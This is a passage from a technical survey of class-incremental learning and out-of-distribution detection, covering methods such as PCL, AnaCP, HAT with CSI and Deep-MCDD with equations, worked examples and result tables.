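Hu and colleagues' method, per-class continual learning (PCL), uses one frozen feature extractor for all classes and trains only a small two-layer network, called a head, for each new class. Each head has a single output $h_i(x)$, and the system chooses the class with the highest output.

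With images of only one class, a head could reduce its classification loss by making its output larger and larger. Hu and colleagues therefore penalise how steeply the output changes with the input:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma(h_i(x))+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x h_i(x)\rVert^{n}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input, which PCL first scales to length 1. The best settings were λ = 0.5 and n = 12.

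The penalty's high power keeps the heads on the same scale. In a simple linear head, h(x) = w·x, whose weights point in the same direction as its class's inputs, the output and the slope both equal the length of w. The penalty is 0.5 at a length of 1 and 2,048 at a length of 2. The total loss is lowest at a length of about 0.77, whatever the class. This is close to the average slope of 0.736 that Hu and colleagues measured on MNIST. With ordinary weight decay in place of their penalty, the slope reached 5.11.

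The ablation is the clearest evidence of how much comparability matters. The table gives percent accuracy when classes arrive one at a time. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use pretrained features, but those on MNIST don't.

| Version of PCL | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 11.35 | 9.10 | 1.22 |
| With the slope penalty | 89.58 | 82.80 | 59.10 |
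| With inputs scaled to length 1 as well | 96.31 | 84.11 | 61.57 |
| With shared weights partly removed as well | 97.00 | 84.93 | 63.61 |

Without the penalty, the heads do no better than guessing, even on good features. The method in the last row subtracts a tenth of the heads' average weights from each head at test time, which reduces the effect of what the classes have in common.

Most of PCL's accuracy on photographs comes from its pretrained feature extractor. Hu and colleagues pretrained the extractor on ImageNet, after removing classes similar to those in CIFAR. Without the pretrained extractor, PCL's accuracy fell from 84.93% to 31.58% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.61% to 5.58% on CIFAR-100. Orthogonal weights modification, an earlier method that uses no one-class classifiers, got 83.03% on CIFAR-10 with the same features, only 1.9 points less than PCL.

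All these figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues trained for 500 epochs and reported the highest accuracy reached in each run, for both PCL and the other methods. Someone without labelled test data wouldn't know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

PCL has a practical advantage over ILCOC when classes arrive one at a time. It needs only data from the new class, while ILCOC's negative-suppression loss has no images to use in that case.

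### The cost of one network per class

The memory needed by any method that adds a network for each class grows in proportion to the number of classes, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of ILCOC. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the 200 networks needed for Tiny-ImageNet have about 2.2 billion, which take up 8.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The 100,000 training images, at 64 by 64 pixels, take up 1.2 gigabytes uncompressed. Keeping all the images would use less memory than the networks do, so ILCOC makes sense only when keeping old images is forbidden or impossible.

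Computation also grows with each new class. Classifying one image requires running all 200 networks, and when the last class is trained, its images must pass through the 199 older networks as well as the new one.

A PCL head for CIFAR has 64,100 weights, so 200 of them have 12.8 million, about as many as a ResNet-18. The students that Zając and colleagues use are also small. They also note that keeping classes separate prevents the system from using what it learned about earlier classes to learn a new one. A shared feature extractor reduces this problem, because the heads don't each have to learn what edges, fur and wheels look like.

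### A single classifier that doesn't forget

With frozen features, separate classifiers are no longer necessary to avoid forgetting. Ridge regression fits a linear classifier by minimising the squared difference between its outputs and the labels, with a penalty on large weights. Let each row of X be the embedding of one training image, and let each row of Y have a 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others. The best weights are

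$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}Q,\qquad G=X^{\top}X,\quad Q=X^{\top}Y$$

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty. Both G and Q are sums over images. When a new task arrives, the builder adds its images' contributions to the stored sums and solves for W again. The result is the same as if all the images had been available at once, although the old ones are gone.

This also supplies the loss that ILCOC lacks. The target output for a new class is 0 on every old image, and G contains enough information about the old images to enforce this. Suppose an old image has the embedding (1, 1) and a new one has (0, 1). If the new class is fitted to the new image alone, with a very small λ, its weights are (0, 1). Its output is then 1 for both images, so it wrongly accepts the old one. Including the old image's contribution to G changes the weights to (−1, 1), and the outputs become 0 for the old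 image and 1 for the new one.

Momeni, Xiao and Liu (2025), in *AnaCP*, build on this idea. They fine-tune a pretrained network on the first task only and then freeze it. Each later task involves these steps:

1. Multiply the embeddings by a fixed random matrix and apply a nonlinear function, which gives 5,000 numbers per image and makes the classes easier to separate with a linear classifier.
2. Choose a target point for each class, starting from the class's average embedding and moving the targets apart.
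3. Use ridge regression to map each image towards its class's target. This has a similar effect to supervised contrastive training, but it requires no gradient descent.
4. Fit the final classifier, also by ridge regression.

The mapping in step 3 changes with every task, so sums stored for the final classifier would soon be out of date. AnaCP instead generates 100 embeddings for each class from a normal distribution with that class's average and a shared covariance matrix, and fits the classifier to these. DisCOIL also generates synthetic data to replace old data, but it generates whole images, which is harder than generating embeddings.

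The table compares its final accuracy with two other uses of the same pretrained networks. Cars contains photographs of 196 car models. MoCo-v3 was trained on ImageNet, which is much smaller than DINOv2's training set.

| Method | Tiny-ImageNet, DINOv2 | Cars, DINOv2 | Tiny-ImageNet, MoCo-v3 | Cars, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class average | 83.17 | 55.36 | 71.01 | 19.79 |
| AnaCP | 87.35 | 90.65 | 79.32 | 78.70 |
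| Fine-tuning on all tasks together | 88.81 | 89.92 | 82.54 | 81.98 |

AnaCP is 1.5 points below joint fine-tuning with DINOv2 on Tiny-ImageNet and slightly above it on Cars. ILCOC gets 16.97% on Tiny-ImageNet with the same number of tasks, 70 points lower than AnaCP. Most of that difference comes from pretraining, since even choosing the nearest class average gets 83.17% with DINOv2, while ILCOC had to learn its features from 500 images per class. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about one-class classifiers themselves, but it shows that someone with a strong pretrained network has no reason to train a deep network for each class.

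AnaCP's own steps matter more when the classes differ in small details, as car models do. With DINOv2, these steps add 35 points to the nearest-average result on car models, compared with 4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

AnaCP also grows more slowly. Each new class adds about 21,000 numbers, based on the paper's list of what AnaCP stores. For 200 classes, it stores 106.6 million numbers, not counting the pretrained network, and most of them are in matrices whose size doesn't depend on the number of classes. Training on CIFAR-100 took 9 minutes and 18 seconds, compared with almost two hours for joint fine-tuning.

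Momeni and colleagues checked for forgetting by telling the system which task each CIFAR-100 image came from. Accuracy on the first task then stayed almost constant as the system learned nine more, so any fall in accuracy when the task isn't given comes mainly from having more classes to choose from. The same check is useful for separate one-class classifiers. If their accuracy is high when the task is given but low when it isn't, this suggests that scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

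The dependence on pretrained features is also the main weakness. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection*, argue that random projections work poorly when the new images are very different from the pretraining data. A larger projection helps, but it can make the matrix G so close to singular that rounding errors distort the solution. Their method uses the first task's images to select useful random features, which keeps the projection small. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) uses a vision-language model instead, and reports a final accuracy 5.42 points above that of existing methods.

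## Rejecting unknown inputs while classes are being added

A system that keeps learning new classes has to accept and correctly classify inputs from every class it has learned so far, and flag inputs from classes it hasn't learned yet. For example, a wildlife camera's classifier trained on foxes and badgers should at first flag a photograph of an otter, but it should accept the same photograph once it has been trained on enough labelled otters.

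Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, point out that a person must still name the new class and check that the flagged inputs belong to it, because detection errors would otherwise end up in the training data. And if the detector accepts the otters that look most like badgers, nobody labels them, so the classifier trains only on the more obvious otters.

### Choosing the task, then the class

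In an earlier paper, Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split class-incremental learning into two predictions: which task an input belongs to, and which class within that task. If no input belongs to two classes or two tasks, then

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k\mid x)=P(\text{task } k\mid x)\cdot P(\text{class } j\mid \text{task } k,\,x)$$

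For example, if a classifier gives the correct task a probability of 0.8 and the correct class within it 0.9, the correct class has a probability of 0.72 overall. The cross-entropy losses of the two predictions are 0.223 and 0.105 nats, which add up to the overall loss of about 0.33. Reducing either loss reduces the total, and a low total requires both to be low because neither can exceed it.

The link with OOD detection comes from giving each task k a detector whose output $q_k(x)$ is the probability that x belongs to that task. Images from the other learned tasks count as OOD. Dividing each output by their sum turns the detectors into a task predictor:

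$$P(\text{task } k\mid x)=\frac{q_k(x)}{\sum_j q_j(x)}$$

If the correct task's detector gives 0.9 and two others give 0.2 and 0.1, the correct task gets 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Kim and colleagues prove that the task-prediction loss approaches zero as the detectors' losses do. If each detector j has a loss of at most $\delta_j$ and k is the correct task, the task-prediction loss is at most

$$e^{\delta_k}\sum_j\left(1-e^{-\delta_j}\right)$$

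In the example this limit is 0.44 nats, and the actual loss is 0.29. The converse of the theorem also holds, because a good task predictor's probabilities can serve as the detectors' outputs.

The limit rises with the number of tasks. Suppose every detector gives 0.9 to images of its own task and 0.1 to all others. The correct task gets a probability of 0.9 with two tasks, 0.5 with ten and 0.32 with twenty. The correct task still ranks first in this example, but real detectors make uneven errors, and each new task adds another detector that might outscore the correct one.

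### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The theorem describes a trained model and, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show how to train one. It also requires low cross-entropy loss, which a high AUROC doesn't guarantee. A detector that assigns a score of 0.02 to every image of its own task and 0.01 to everything else has a perfect AUROC, but its loss on its own images is 3.9 nats, and its scores aren't comparable with those of other detectors.

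Nor does the 2022 theorem cover classes that the system has never learned. If three detectors give an otter 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, all of them reject it, but dividing by the sum still gives the second task a probability of 0.5. Kim and colleagues' 2023 paper adds a "none of these" outcome, whose weight is the product of the detectors' rejection probabilities:

$$P(\text{none}\mid x)=\frac{\prod_k\big(1-q_k(x)\big)}{\sum_k q_k(x)+\prod_k\big(1-q_k(x)\big)}$$

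For the otter, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so "none" gets 0.648/1.048, or 62%. In the earlier example, with outputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, "none" gets only 6%. The theorems still hold with this addition, but they also require each detector to have a low loss on unknown classes, which the builder can't check because they have no images of those classes.

### Continual learners built on CSI

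The theory suggests combining a method that prevents forgetting but needs to be given the task with a strong OOD detector that identifies the task. Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking*, did this with CSI, the contrastive method that uses rotated images as negatives. They used class labels within each task and treated each rotation of a class as a separate class. At test time, the system averages each class's outputs over the four rotations and chooses the class with the highest average from among the classes of all tasks.

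To prevent forgetting, they used hard attention to the task (HAT). For each task, HAT learns a mask of numbers close to 0 or 1 that multiplies the outputs of each layer. Later training can't change the weights between units that earlier tasks rely on. All the tasks share one network, whereas ILCOC needs one for each class.

Kim and colleagues compared CSI with ODIN, which only adjusts a trained network's inputs and outputs. The table shows their results with HAT, in percent. For each task's AUROC, images from the other tasks count as OOD. Accuracy is over all classes after the last task.

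| Dataset and number of tasks | AUROC, ODIN | Accuracy, ODIN | AUROC, CSI | Accuracy, CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 82.5 | 62.6 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 | 77.8 | 41.2 | 84.5 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 75.4 | 25.8 | 86.5 | 54.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 10 | 71.8 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 47.1 |

Detection and accuracy improve together here, but CSI also improves classification within each task. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, accuracy when the system was given the task rose from 84.0% with plain HAT to 92.0% with CSI. Because the system picks the highest output overall, it would still classify every image it gets right without the task correctly if given the task. Dividing accuracy without the task by accuracy with it therefore gives the share of images classifiable within their task for which the system also finds the right task. This share rose from 49% to 69%, so most of the improvement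 in accuracy without the task came from choosing the task better.

HAT with CSI stores no old images, yet it scored 87.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.0% for DER++, which stored 200, and 38.4% for ILCOC. On MNIST it scored 94.4%, slightly below the 96.0% of iCaRL, which, like DER++, stores old images.

Kim and colleagues also applied ODIN to nine existing continual learners on CIFAR-100. AUROC and accuracy usually moved in the same direction. For DER++, AUROC rose from 86.0% to 88.2% and accuracy from 53.7% to 55.3%. The exception was learning without forgetting (LwF), whose AUROC fell from 88.3% to 87.1% while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.8%. They attribute this to ODIN's temperature setting, which happened to reduce LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks. Having comparable scores across tasks can therefore matter more for accuracy than a small change in AUROC.

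A more direct way to make the scores comparable is to scale and shift each task's outputs, using a few stored images from all the tasks to choose one scale and one shift per task. This doesn't change the ranking of classes within a task, so any gain in accuracy comes from choosing better between tasks. It raised the accuracy of HAT with CSI from 45.7% to 51.7% on Tiny-ImageNet with five tasks, but only from 87.8% to 88.0% on CIFAR-10.

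All these accuracies are for images of learned classes. The 2023 paper also measures detection of unlearned classes by AUROC, but Kim and colleagues left choosing a threshold to future work.

### How detection changes as tasks accumulate

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They split CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and trained a small ResNet with 15 continual learning methods. They combined each method with 14 detectors, which gave 210 combinations, and tested another 252 in which the training was also designed to help detection. At each stage, they counted the classes learned so far as in-distribution and those of later tasks as OOD.

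The table gives the average AUROC in percent for seven ways of training, with the top softmax probability as the score. Gupta and colleagues report the results with modified training and the change from ordinary training, and each figure here is the result minus the change.

| Training method | How it limits forgetting | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Retrains on all data so far | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
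| ER-ACE | Replays stored images | 68.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Experience replay | Replays stored images | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| BiC | Replays images and corrects the bias towards new classes | 68.0 | 64.7 | 62.7 |
| iCaRL | Replays images and classifies by the nearest class average | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| LwF | Keeps outputs close to those of the previous network | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| DynamicER | Adds new features for each task | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |

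Joint training stays at about 74% regardless of the number of tasks, so the decline in the other rows comes from learning the tasks in sequence. DynamicER had the second-highest classification accuracy of the 15 methods, averaged over the whole sequence, but it is the worst detector in the table and is close to guessing with 20 tasks.

Simple scores (top probability, entropy, the largest logit and the energy score) gave the most reliable results across training methods, while the Mahalanobis distance usually did much worse. The Mahalanobis distance relies on class averages, which Gupta and colleagues calculated when each class arrived and didn't recompute. Later training moves the embeddings, so the stored averages go out of date. With iCaRL, however, the Mahalanobis distance did 12 points better than with joint training, perhaps because iCaRL also relies on class averages.

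Training on outliers had mixed effects. With ten tasks, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of experience replay from 64.8% to 71.7% with almost no loss of accuracy. It lowered iCaRL's AUROC from 62.8% to 55.2% and its average accuracy by 33 points. PixMix, which mixes training images with pictures of fractals, improved detection for all six sequential methods in the table with 5 and 10 tasks, and for all but ER-ACE with 20.

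These averages don't show which known classes are hardest to distinguish from unknown inputs. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*, tested a classifier against each earlier task separately and found that it was much worse at distinguishing unknown images from old classes than from recent ones. *OpenCIL* (2024), an earlier benchmark with 60 combinations of methods, also found a bias towards newly added classes.

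Udayangani and colleagues build their classifier on a frozen pretrained transformer. It passes each number of the embedding through a row of bell-shaped functions, each of which responds only to a narrow range of values. To protect old classes, they make these functions narrower for older tasks, so the classifier responds less to inputs that are merely similar. They also multiply the top probability by the input's similarity to the closest of several vectors learned for each task.

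On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, the two changes reduced FPR95 from 59.7% to 48.7% with five tasks, but only from 71.1% to 68.3% with ten. Accuracy fell by less than 1 point in both cases. The detector still accepts at least about half of the unknown birds, so pretraining hasn't solved the problem for similar classes. The formula for the widths also includes the total number of tasks, which someone adding classes as they turn up won't know in advance.

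### When each task brings a new kind of normal object

In a factory, a new task may be a new product. The detector trains only on undamaged examples and has to find defects in the new product without getting worse at finding them in the old ones. Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026), in *InCLAD*, built 17 sequences of products from five collections of industrial photographs, with 3 to 27 products each. They trained nine anomaly detectors on one product after another, first without measures against forgetting and then with them.

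Most detectors were adapted by replaying old normal images. PaDiM instead keeps a separate model for each product. Each model fits a Gaussian distribution to the normal embeddings at each position in the image. PaDiM scores a new image with every model and uses the lowest score, so nobody has to specify which product the image shows.

Averaged over the sequences from single collections, these measures raised the AUROC from 0.588 to 0.737 for flagging defective images and from 0.718 to 0.860 for locating the defects within an image. The order of products also affected the results. With protection against forgetting, image-level AUROC was 0.764 when the easy products came first and 0.708 when the hard ones did.

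Marcjan and colleagues measure forgetting by backward transfer, which they define as the average difference between a detector's later AUROC on a product and its AUROC just after learning it. On BTAD, which has three products, protection against forgetting changed backward transfer from −0.289 to −0.046 when the easy products came first. In the 27-product sequence, unprotected detectors had a backward transfer of only −0.026, but their average AUROC was 0.526, barely better than guessing. By the stated definition, their AUROC on products they had just learned would have averaged only about 0.55, which conflicts with the paper's account of them often doing well on new products. The figures would fit better if backward transfer were the average change per training step, which gets smaller in longer sequences. It is therefore safer to compare methods on the same sequence than to compare forgetting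 between sequences.

CFA, one of the three detectors in the 27-product test, also keeps the normal images of every product to rebuild its memory after each update, so its results don't show how well a detector can perform when a factory has to delete old images.

*Memory-Bounded Continuation of Greedy Sampling for Continual Anomaly Detection* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContCore, which handles new products without retraining its network or needing unlimited storage. ContCore stores the network's embeddings of small image patches, and a patch's anomaly score is its distance to the nearest stored embedding. When a new product arrives, ContCore adds the new embeddings that are furthest from those already stored, then reduces the combined set to a fixed size by repeatedly keeping the embedding furthest from those already kept.

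Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, the memory holds 0 and 10, and a new product has patches at 9, 12, 20 and 21. If ContCore can add two, it picks 21, which is 11 away from the nearest stored value, and then 12. If the memory only has room for three, it keeps 0, 21 and 10 and drops 12. A normal patch at 12 then has a score of 2 instead of 0. Forgetting slightly raises the scores of old normal patches rather than suddenly erasing everything about a product.

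Jung and colleagues prove a limit on how far the stored set can be from one chosen with access to all the data. But the limit includes a term for each reduction of the memory, so it can grow with every new product. If each reduction can leave an embedding another 0.1 from its nearest stored neighbour, 15 reductions could add 1.5.

In practice, ContCore's losses were small on MVTec. After learning the dataset's 15 kinds of product one at a time, it had an average AUROC of 98.8% and a forgetting measure of 0.1 points, compared with 76.0% and 10.2 points for CDAD, which repeatedly trains an image generator. Low forgetting doesn't guarantee good detection. In a test with 14 kinds of product followed by one more, another method, DNE, also had a forgetting measure of 0.1 points, but its AUROC was 79.2%, compared with 98.3% for ContCore.

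A sequence of tasks can test methods for preventing forgetting only if a detector trained without them would forget. In *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026) address this problem for records of network traffic, where successive days may contain nearly the same normal activity. They remove tasks that no detector can learn and tasks that detectors trained on other tasks already handle. They then check that training in sequence without a method for preventing forgetting causes measurable forgetting.

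### Resetting the threshold after adding a class

Most of these results are AUROCs, but a working system also needs a threshold. Adding a class can make the old threshold wrong even if the detector ranks inputs as well as before.

Adding classes can raise the entropy of a familiar image. In the earlier ten-class IsoMax example, a familiar image had an entropy of 2.29 nats. If ten more classes are added, with prototypes as far from the image as those of the nine wrong classes, its entropy rises to 2.99. Entropy over ten classes cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, so a threshold set with ten classes would flag this image and others like it. Dividing the entropy by ln N, where N is the number of classes, would remove most of this shift, but not changes caused by retraining the network.

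A system of separate one-class classifiers can accept more unknown inputs as classes are added. Suppose the system accepts an input if any classifier accepts it, and each classifier wrongly accepts 1% of unknown inputs. If their errors are independent, a system with ten classifiers accepts 9.6% of unknown inputs, and one with a hundred accepts 63%. To keep the total at 10% with a hundred classifiers, each could wrongly accept only about 0.1%. Freezing the existing classifiers and their thresholds preserves how often each accepts its own class, but doesn't prevent this increase.

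Setting the new threshold on the newest data alone is also risky. Marcjan and colleagues do this for their adapted detectors, setting the threshold at the score that 99% of the newest product's training images fall below. Suppose undamaged images of the new product have scores spread evenly between 0 and 2, and those of an older product between 1 and 3. The threshold would be 1.98, and the detector would flag 51% of undamaged images of the older product, which the AUROC for each product would not show.

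*T-QPM* (2026), a method for vision-language models whose data changes over time, sets its threshold on the first training data and keeps it for all later periods. This works only while the scores of familiar inputs stay on the same scale.

If the builder can keep a few held-out images of each class, the threshold is easy to maintain:

1. After each update, score the held-out images of all classes again with the new model. Stored scores from the old model may no longer apply.
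2. Move test images of the newly learned class from the OOD side to the in-distribution side.
3. Set the threshold again, and check the acceptance rate of each class separately. If a detector accepts 99% of images in ten classes and 55% in an eleventh, its average over the classes is still 95%.
4. Measure how many images of the remaining unknown classes the detector now accepts.

Without old images, the choices are worse. Generated images, like those DisCOIL uses for training, could replace the held-out ones, but only if they get similar scores to real images. Another option is to use recent inputs from the deployed system, although these are unlabelled and some may be OOD. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a way to do this with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The method uses stored old scores to help estimate what share of recent inputs are OOD,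 and sets the threshold for each batch using only earlier batches. The guarantee depends on few OOD inputs having scores typical of familiar ones. This holds when unknown inputs look very different, but may fail for a new class that resembles the known ones.

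## How the detectors' formulas relate

Most of the scores used by entropy-based detectors, Deep SVDD and contrastive one-class classifiers depend on the distances between an input's embedding and some reference points. Let $r_j$ be a reference point and $f_j$ the network whose embeddings go with it. The distance for an input x is

$$d_j(x)=\lVert f_j(x)-r_j\rVert$$

| Method | Networks | Reference points | Anomaly score |
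|---|---|---|---|
| IsoMax | One | A learned prototype for each class | Entropy of the softmax of the negative distances |
| IsoMax+ | One, with embeddings scaled to length 1 | A learned prototype for each class | Smallest distance |
| Deep SVDD | One | One fixed centre | Squared distance |
| ILCOC | One for each class | One centre for each network | None tested; the smallest squared distance is the obvious choice |
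| Nearest neighbours | One | Every training example | Smallest distance |

Contrastive training fits the same notation. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The SimCLR loss for a copy at distance $d_+$ from its positive and $d_j$ from each negative is therefore

$$\ell=-\ln\frac{e^{-d_+^2/2\tau}}{e^{-d_+^2/2\tau}+\sum_j e^{-d_j^2/2\tau}}$$

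In the earlier example, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the squared distances are 0.2 and 1.8, and both formulas give a loss of 0.184. The IsoMax loss has the same form, but uses plain distances instead of squared ones and the entropic scale instead of 1/(2τ). IsoMax also has only one reference point per class, whereas SimCLR uses every other copy in the batch as a reference point.

### The two halves of the classification loss

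Let $D_j$ be the quantity that a classifier turns into a probability, either $d_j$ or its square. For a training image of class k, the cross-entropy loss splits into two terms:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{-D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-D_j}}=D_k+\ln\sum_j e^{-D_j}$$

The first term pulls the image towards its own reference point, while the second, which comes from the softmax's normalisation, pushes it away from all the reference points.

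With a single class, the second term is $-D_1$ and cancels the first, so an entropic detector gives no signal. The loss is also always zero, so it can't train the network. Dropping the normalisation leaves $D_1$. If $D_1$ is a squared distance and the reference point is fixed, the average of $D_1$ over the training data is the one-class Deep SVDD loss without weight decay.

The normalisation penalises collapse. A collapsed network gives every image the same probabilities, so its average loss over N equally common classes is at least ln N, or 2.30 for ten classes. Deep SVDD's loss has no normalisation term, so its designers had to restrict the network to prevent collapse.

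But the normalisation also removes information about absolute distance, as in the two-prototype example. The energy score keeps this information. With logits of $-D_j$, its negative is

$$-\ln\sum_j e^{-D_j}$$

With one class, this score is $D_1$, the Deep SVDD score. With N classes, it is at most ln N below the smallest $D_j$. In that example, it is −0.02 for the input at distances of 0 and 4, and 19.98 for the input at distances of 20 and 24. However, a score that includes absolute distance is useful only if training makes that distance informative. IsoMax training doesn't, which is why the distance to the nearest prototype worked badly as a score.

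### One network or several

With many classes, IsoMax computes all the distances in one network, while ILCOC uses a separate network for each class. Both pick the class with the smallest distance, so they would choose the same class if given the same distances. During training, a shared classifier's loss compares an image's distances to all the reference points, so it penalises any class whose distances are too small on other classes' images. Separately trained networks lack this comparison, and *Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning via Discriminative and Comparable One-class Classifiers* attributes both weak discriminability and weak comparability to independent training.

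Sun and colleagues designed ILCOC's losses to restore both properties. The classifier-contrastive loss, $\max\{0, D_i-D_j\}$, is closely related to cross-entropy. With only a new class i and an older class j, the cross-entropy loss with a scale E, divided by E, is

$$\frac{1}{E}\ln\left(1+e^{E(D_i-D_j)}\right)$$

As E grows, this formula approaches the classifier-contrastive loss. The earlier cat photograph has squared distances of 0.09 and 0.06, so its classifier-contrastive loss is 0.03. The formula gives 0.085 for E = 10 and 0.030 for E = 1,000. At a finite scale, training with cross-entropy keeps widening the gap after the correct class has the smaller distance, whereas training with ILCOC's loss stops changing the distances once they are equal. Training a shared classifier can also change both distances, while ILCOC trains only the new network.

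| Change | What it provides | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Applying softmax to the distances | A penalty for collapse | Absolute distance |
| Using one class and dropping the normalisation | A score based on absolute distance | The penalty for collapse; information from class labels |
| Training a separate network for each class | Protection from forgetting | Comparability; features shared between classes |

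### Deep-MCDD: one network with a sphere for each class

A detector can use both absolute distance and the comparison between classes. Deep-MCDD, from *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lee, Yu and Yu, 2020), does this by training one network to place each class inside its own sphere. In the simpler of its two versions, the loss penalises a training image for being outside its own class's sphere or inside another's.

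The main version replaces each sphere with a Gaussian distribution that has the same spread in every direction. Class j has a learned mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. For embeddings with m coordinates,

$$D_j(x)=\frac{\lVert f(x)-\mu_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+m\ln\sigma_j$$

$D_j$ is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density, apart from a constant. For example, suppose a two-dimensional embedding is 3 units from each of two class means, and the classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3. $D_j$ is 4.5 for the first class and 2.7 for the second, so the input fits the more spread-out class better.

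Leaving out a learned constant for each class, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=D_k+\frac{1}{\nu}\left(D_k+\ln\sum_j e^{-D_j}\right)$$

The term outside the brackets is a multi-class version of the Deep SVDD loss, and the brackets contain the ordinary classification loss. With a small ν, the method is therefore close to a classifier, and with a large ν it is close to Deep SVDD with several centres. For images, Lee and colleagues set ν to 0.1 or 0.01, which gives the classification loss 10 or 100 times the weight of the Deep SVDD term. When ν was too large, the network couldn't learn to classify.

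Every standard deviation must also be at least 1, so that $D_j$ behaves like a proper distance. More importantly, this stops the loss from falling without limit. Otherwise, training could place all of a class's embeddings exactly on their mean and shrink the standard deviation towards zero.

The anomaly score is the smallest $D_j$, so an input far from every class scores high even if one class is clearly the nearest.

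### How well Deep-MCDD worked

Lee and colleagues tested Deep-MCDD on four tabular datasets: gas sensor readings, space shuttle data, motor diagnostics, and MNIST with each pixel as a column. They left out each class in turn, trained on the others and used the missing class as the OOD data. They compared Deep-MCDD with two scores from an ordinary classifier: its top probability and the plain Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged here over the left-out classes.

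| Dataset | Classes | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Deep-MCDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GasSensor | 6 | 74.3 | 87.7 | 98.0 |
| Shuttle | 7 | 60.6 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| DriveDiagnosis | 11 | 42.5 | 83.8 | 87.0 |
| MNIST | 10 | 73.6 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

The averages for DriveDiagnosis don't show that the Mahalanobis detector did better than Deep-MCDD for 6 of the 11 left-out classes, in one case by 84.7% to 62.8%. Deep-MCDD also classified MNIST less accurately than the ordinary classifier. Its average accuracy was 96.6% rather than 98.0%, which means about 70% more mistakes.

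On photographs, Deep-MCDD had the highest AUROC in 16 of 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The largest gain was for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on LSUN scenes, where it reached 85.0%, compared with 66.4% and 67.5% for the other two scores. The two combinations where it fell short both used CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set. Classification accuracy rose slightly on all three training sets, for example from 93.9% to 95.0% with a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

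Deep-MCDD also beat Deep SVDD on the tabular data, which suggests that class labels help even when the only aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. With distance to the nearest class centre as the score, two earlier distance-based classifiers, ProtoNet and Deep-NCM, did much worse than Deep-MCDD. Like IsoMax, both train only on how an input's distances compare with each other, so this result supports the view that the loss must include absolute distance for it to work as a score.

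### Two kinds of entropy

IsoMax gives its predictions high entropy, while Deep SVDD, by one account, gives its embeddings low entropy. These aims don't conflict, because they concern different distributions. Predictive entropy describes the class probabilities for one input, while embedding entropy measures how widely the embeddings of many inputs spread through space.

The account comes from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019), which introduces Deep SAD. For a Gaussian distribution over m coordinates with standard deviation σ in every direction, the entropy is

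$$H(Z)=\frac{m}{2}\left(1+\ln 2\pi\sigma^2\right)$$

Halving σ lowers the entropy of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of m coordinates by m ln 2. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy by 1.386 nats in two dimensions, from 2.838 to 1.452, and by 88.7 nats in 128 dimensions. Unlike predictive entropy, this entropy has no lower limit. It is negative for small σ and falls towards minus infinity as a network collapses and σ approaches zero.

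Shrinking the embeddings and prototypes can raise the predictive entropy while lowering the entropy of the embeddings. In the earlier two-class IsoMax example, an image is 1.0 from its own class's prototype and 1.5 from the other. Halving every embedding and prototype reduces these distances to 0.5 and 0.75. The predictive entropy then rises from 0.663 to 0.685 nats, while the entropy of the embeddings, if they are two-dimensional, falls by 1.386 nats.

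The link between Deep SVDD and low entropy is an inequality unless the embeddings are Gaussian. If M is their average squared distance from the centre, then for any distribution with a density

$$H(Z)\le\frac{m}{2}\ln\frac{2\pi e M}{m}$$

The two sides are equal only for a Gaussian centred on c with the same variance in every direction. The Deep SVDD loss is M plus weight decay, so training lowers an upper bound on the entropy. The entropy could be far below that bound, for instance if the embeddings form several tight clusters.

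Low entropy can't be the only aim, because a network that maps every input to the same point has the lowest possible entropy. Deep SAD's account therefore adds a second aim, high mutual information between the input and its embedding, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the input. Training an autoencoder first serves this aim, since the decoder has to reconstruct the input from the embedding. But the loss used in later training depends only on distances, so it doesn't reward keeping that information.

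### Using known anomalies

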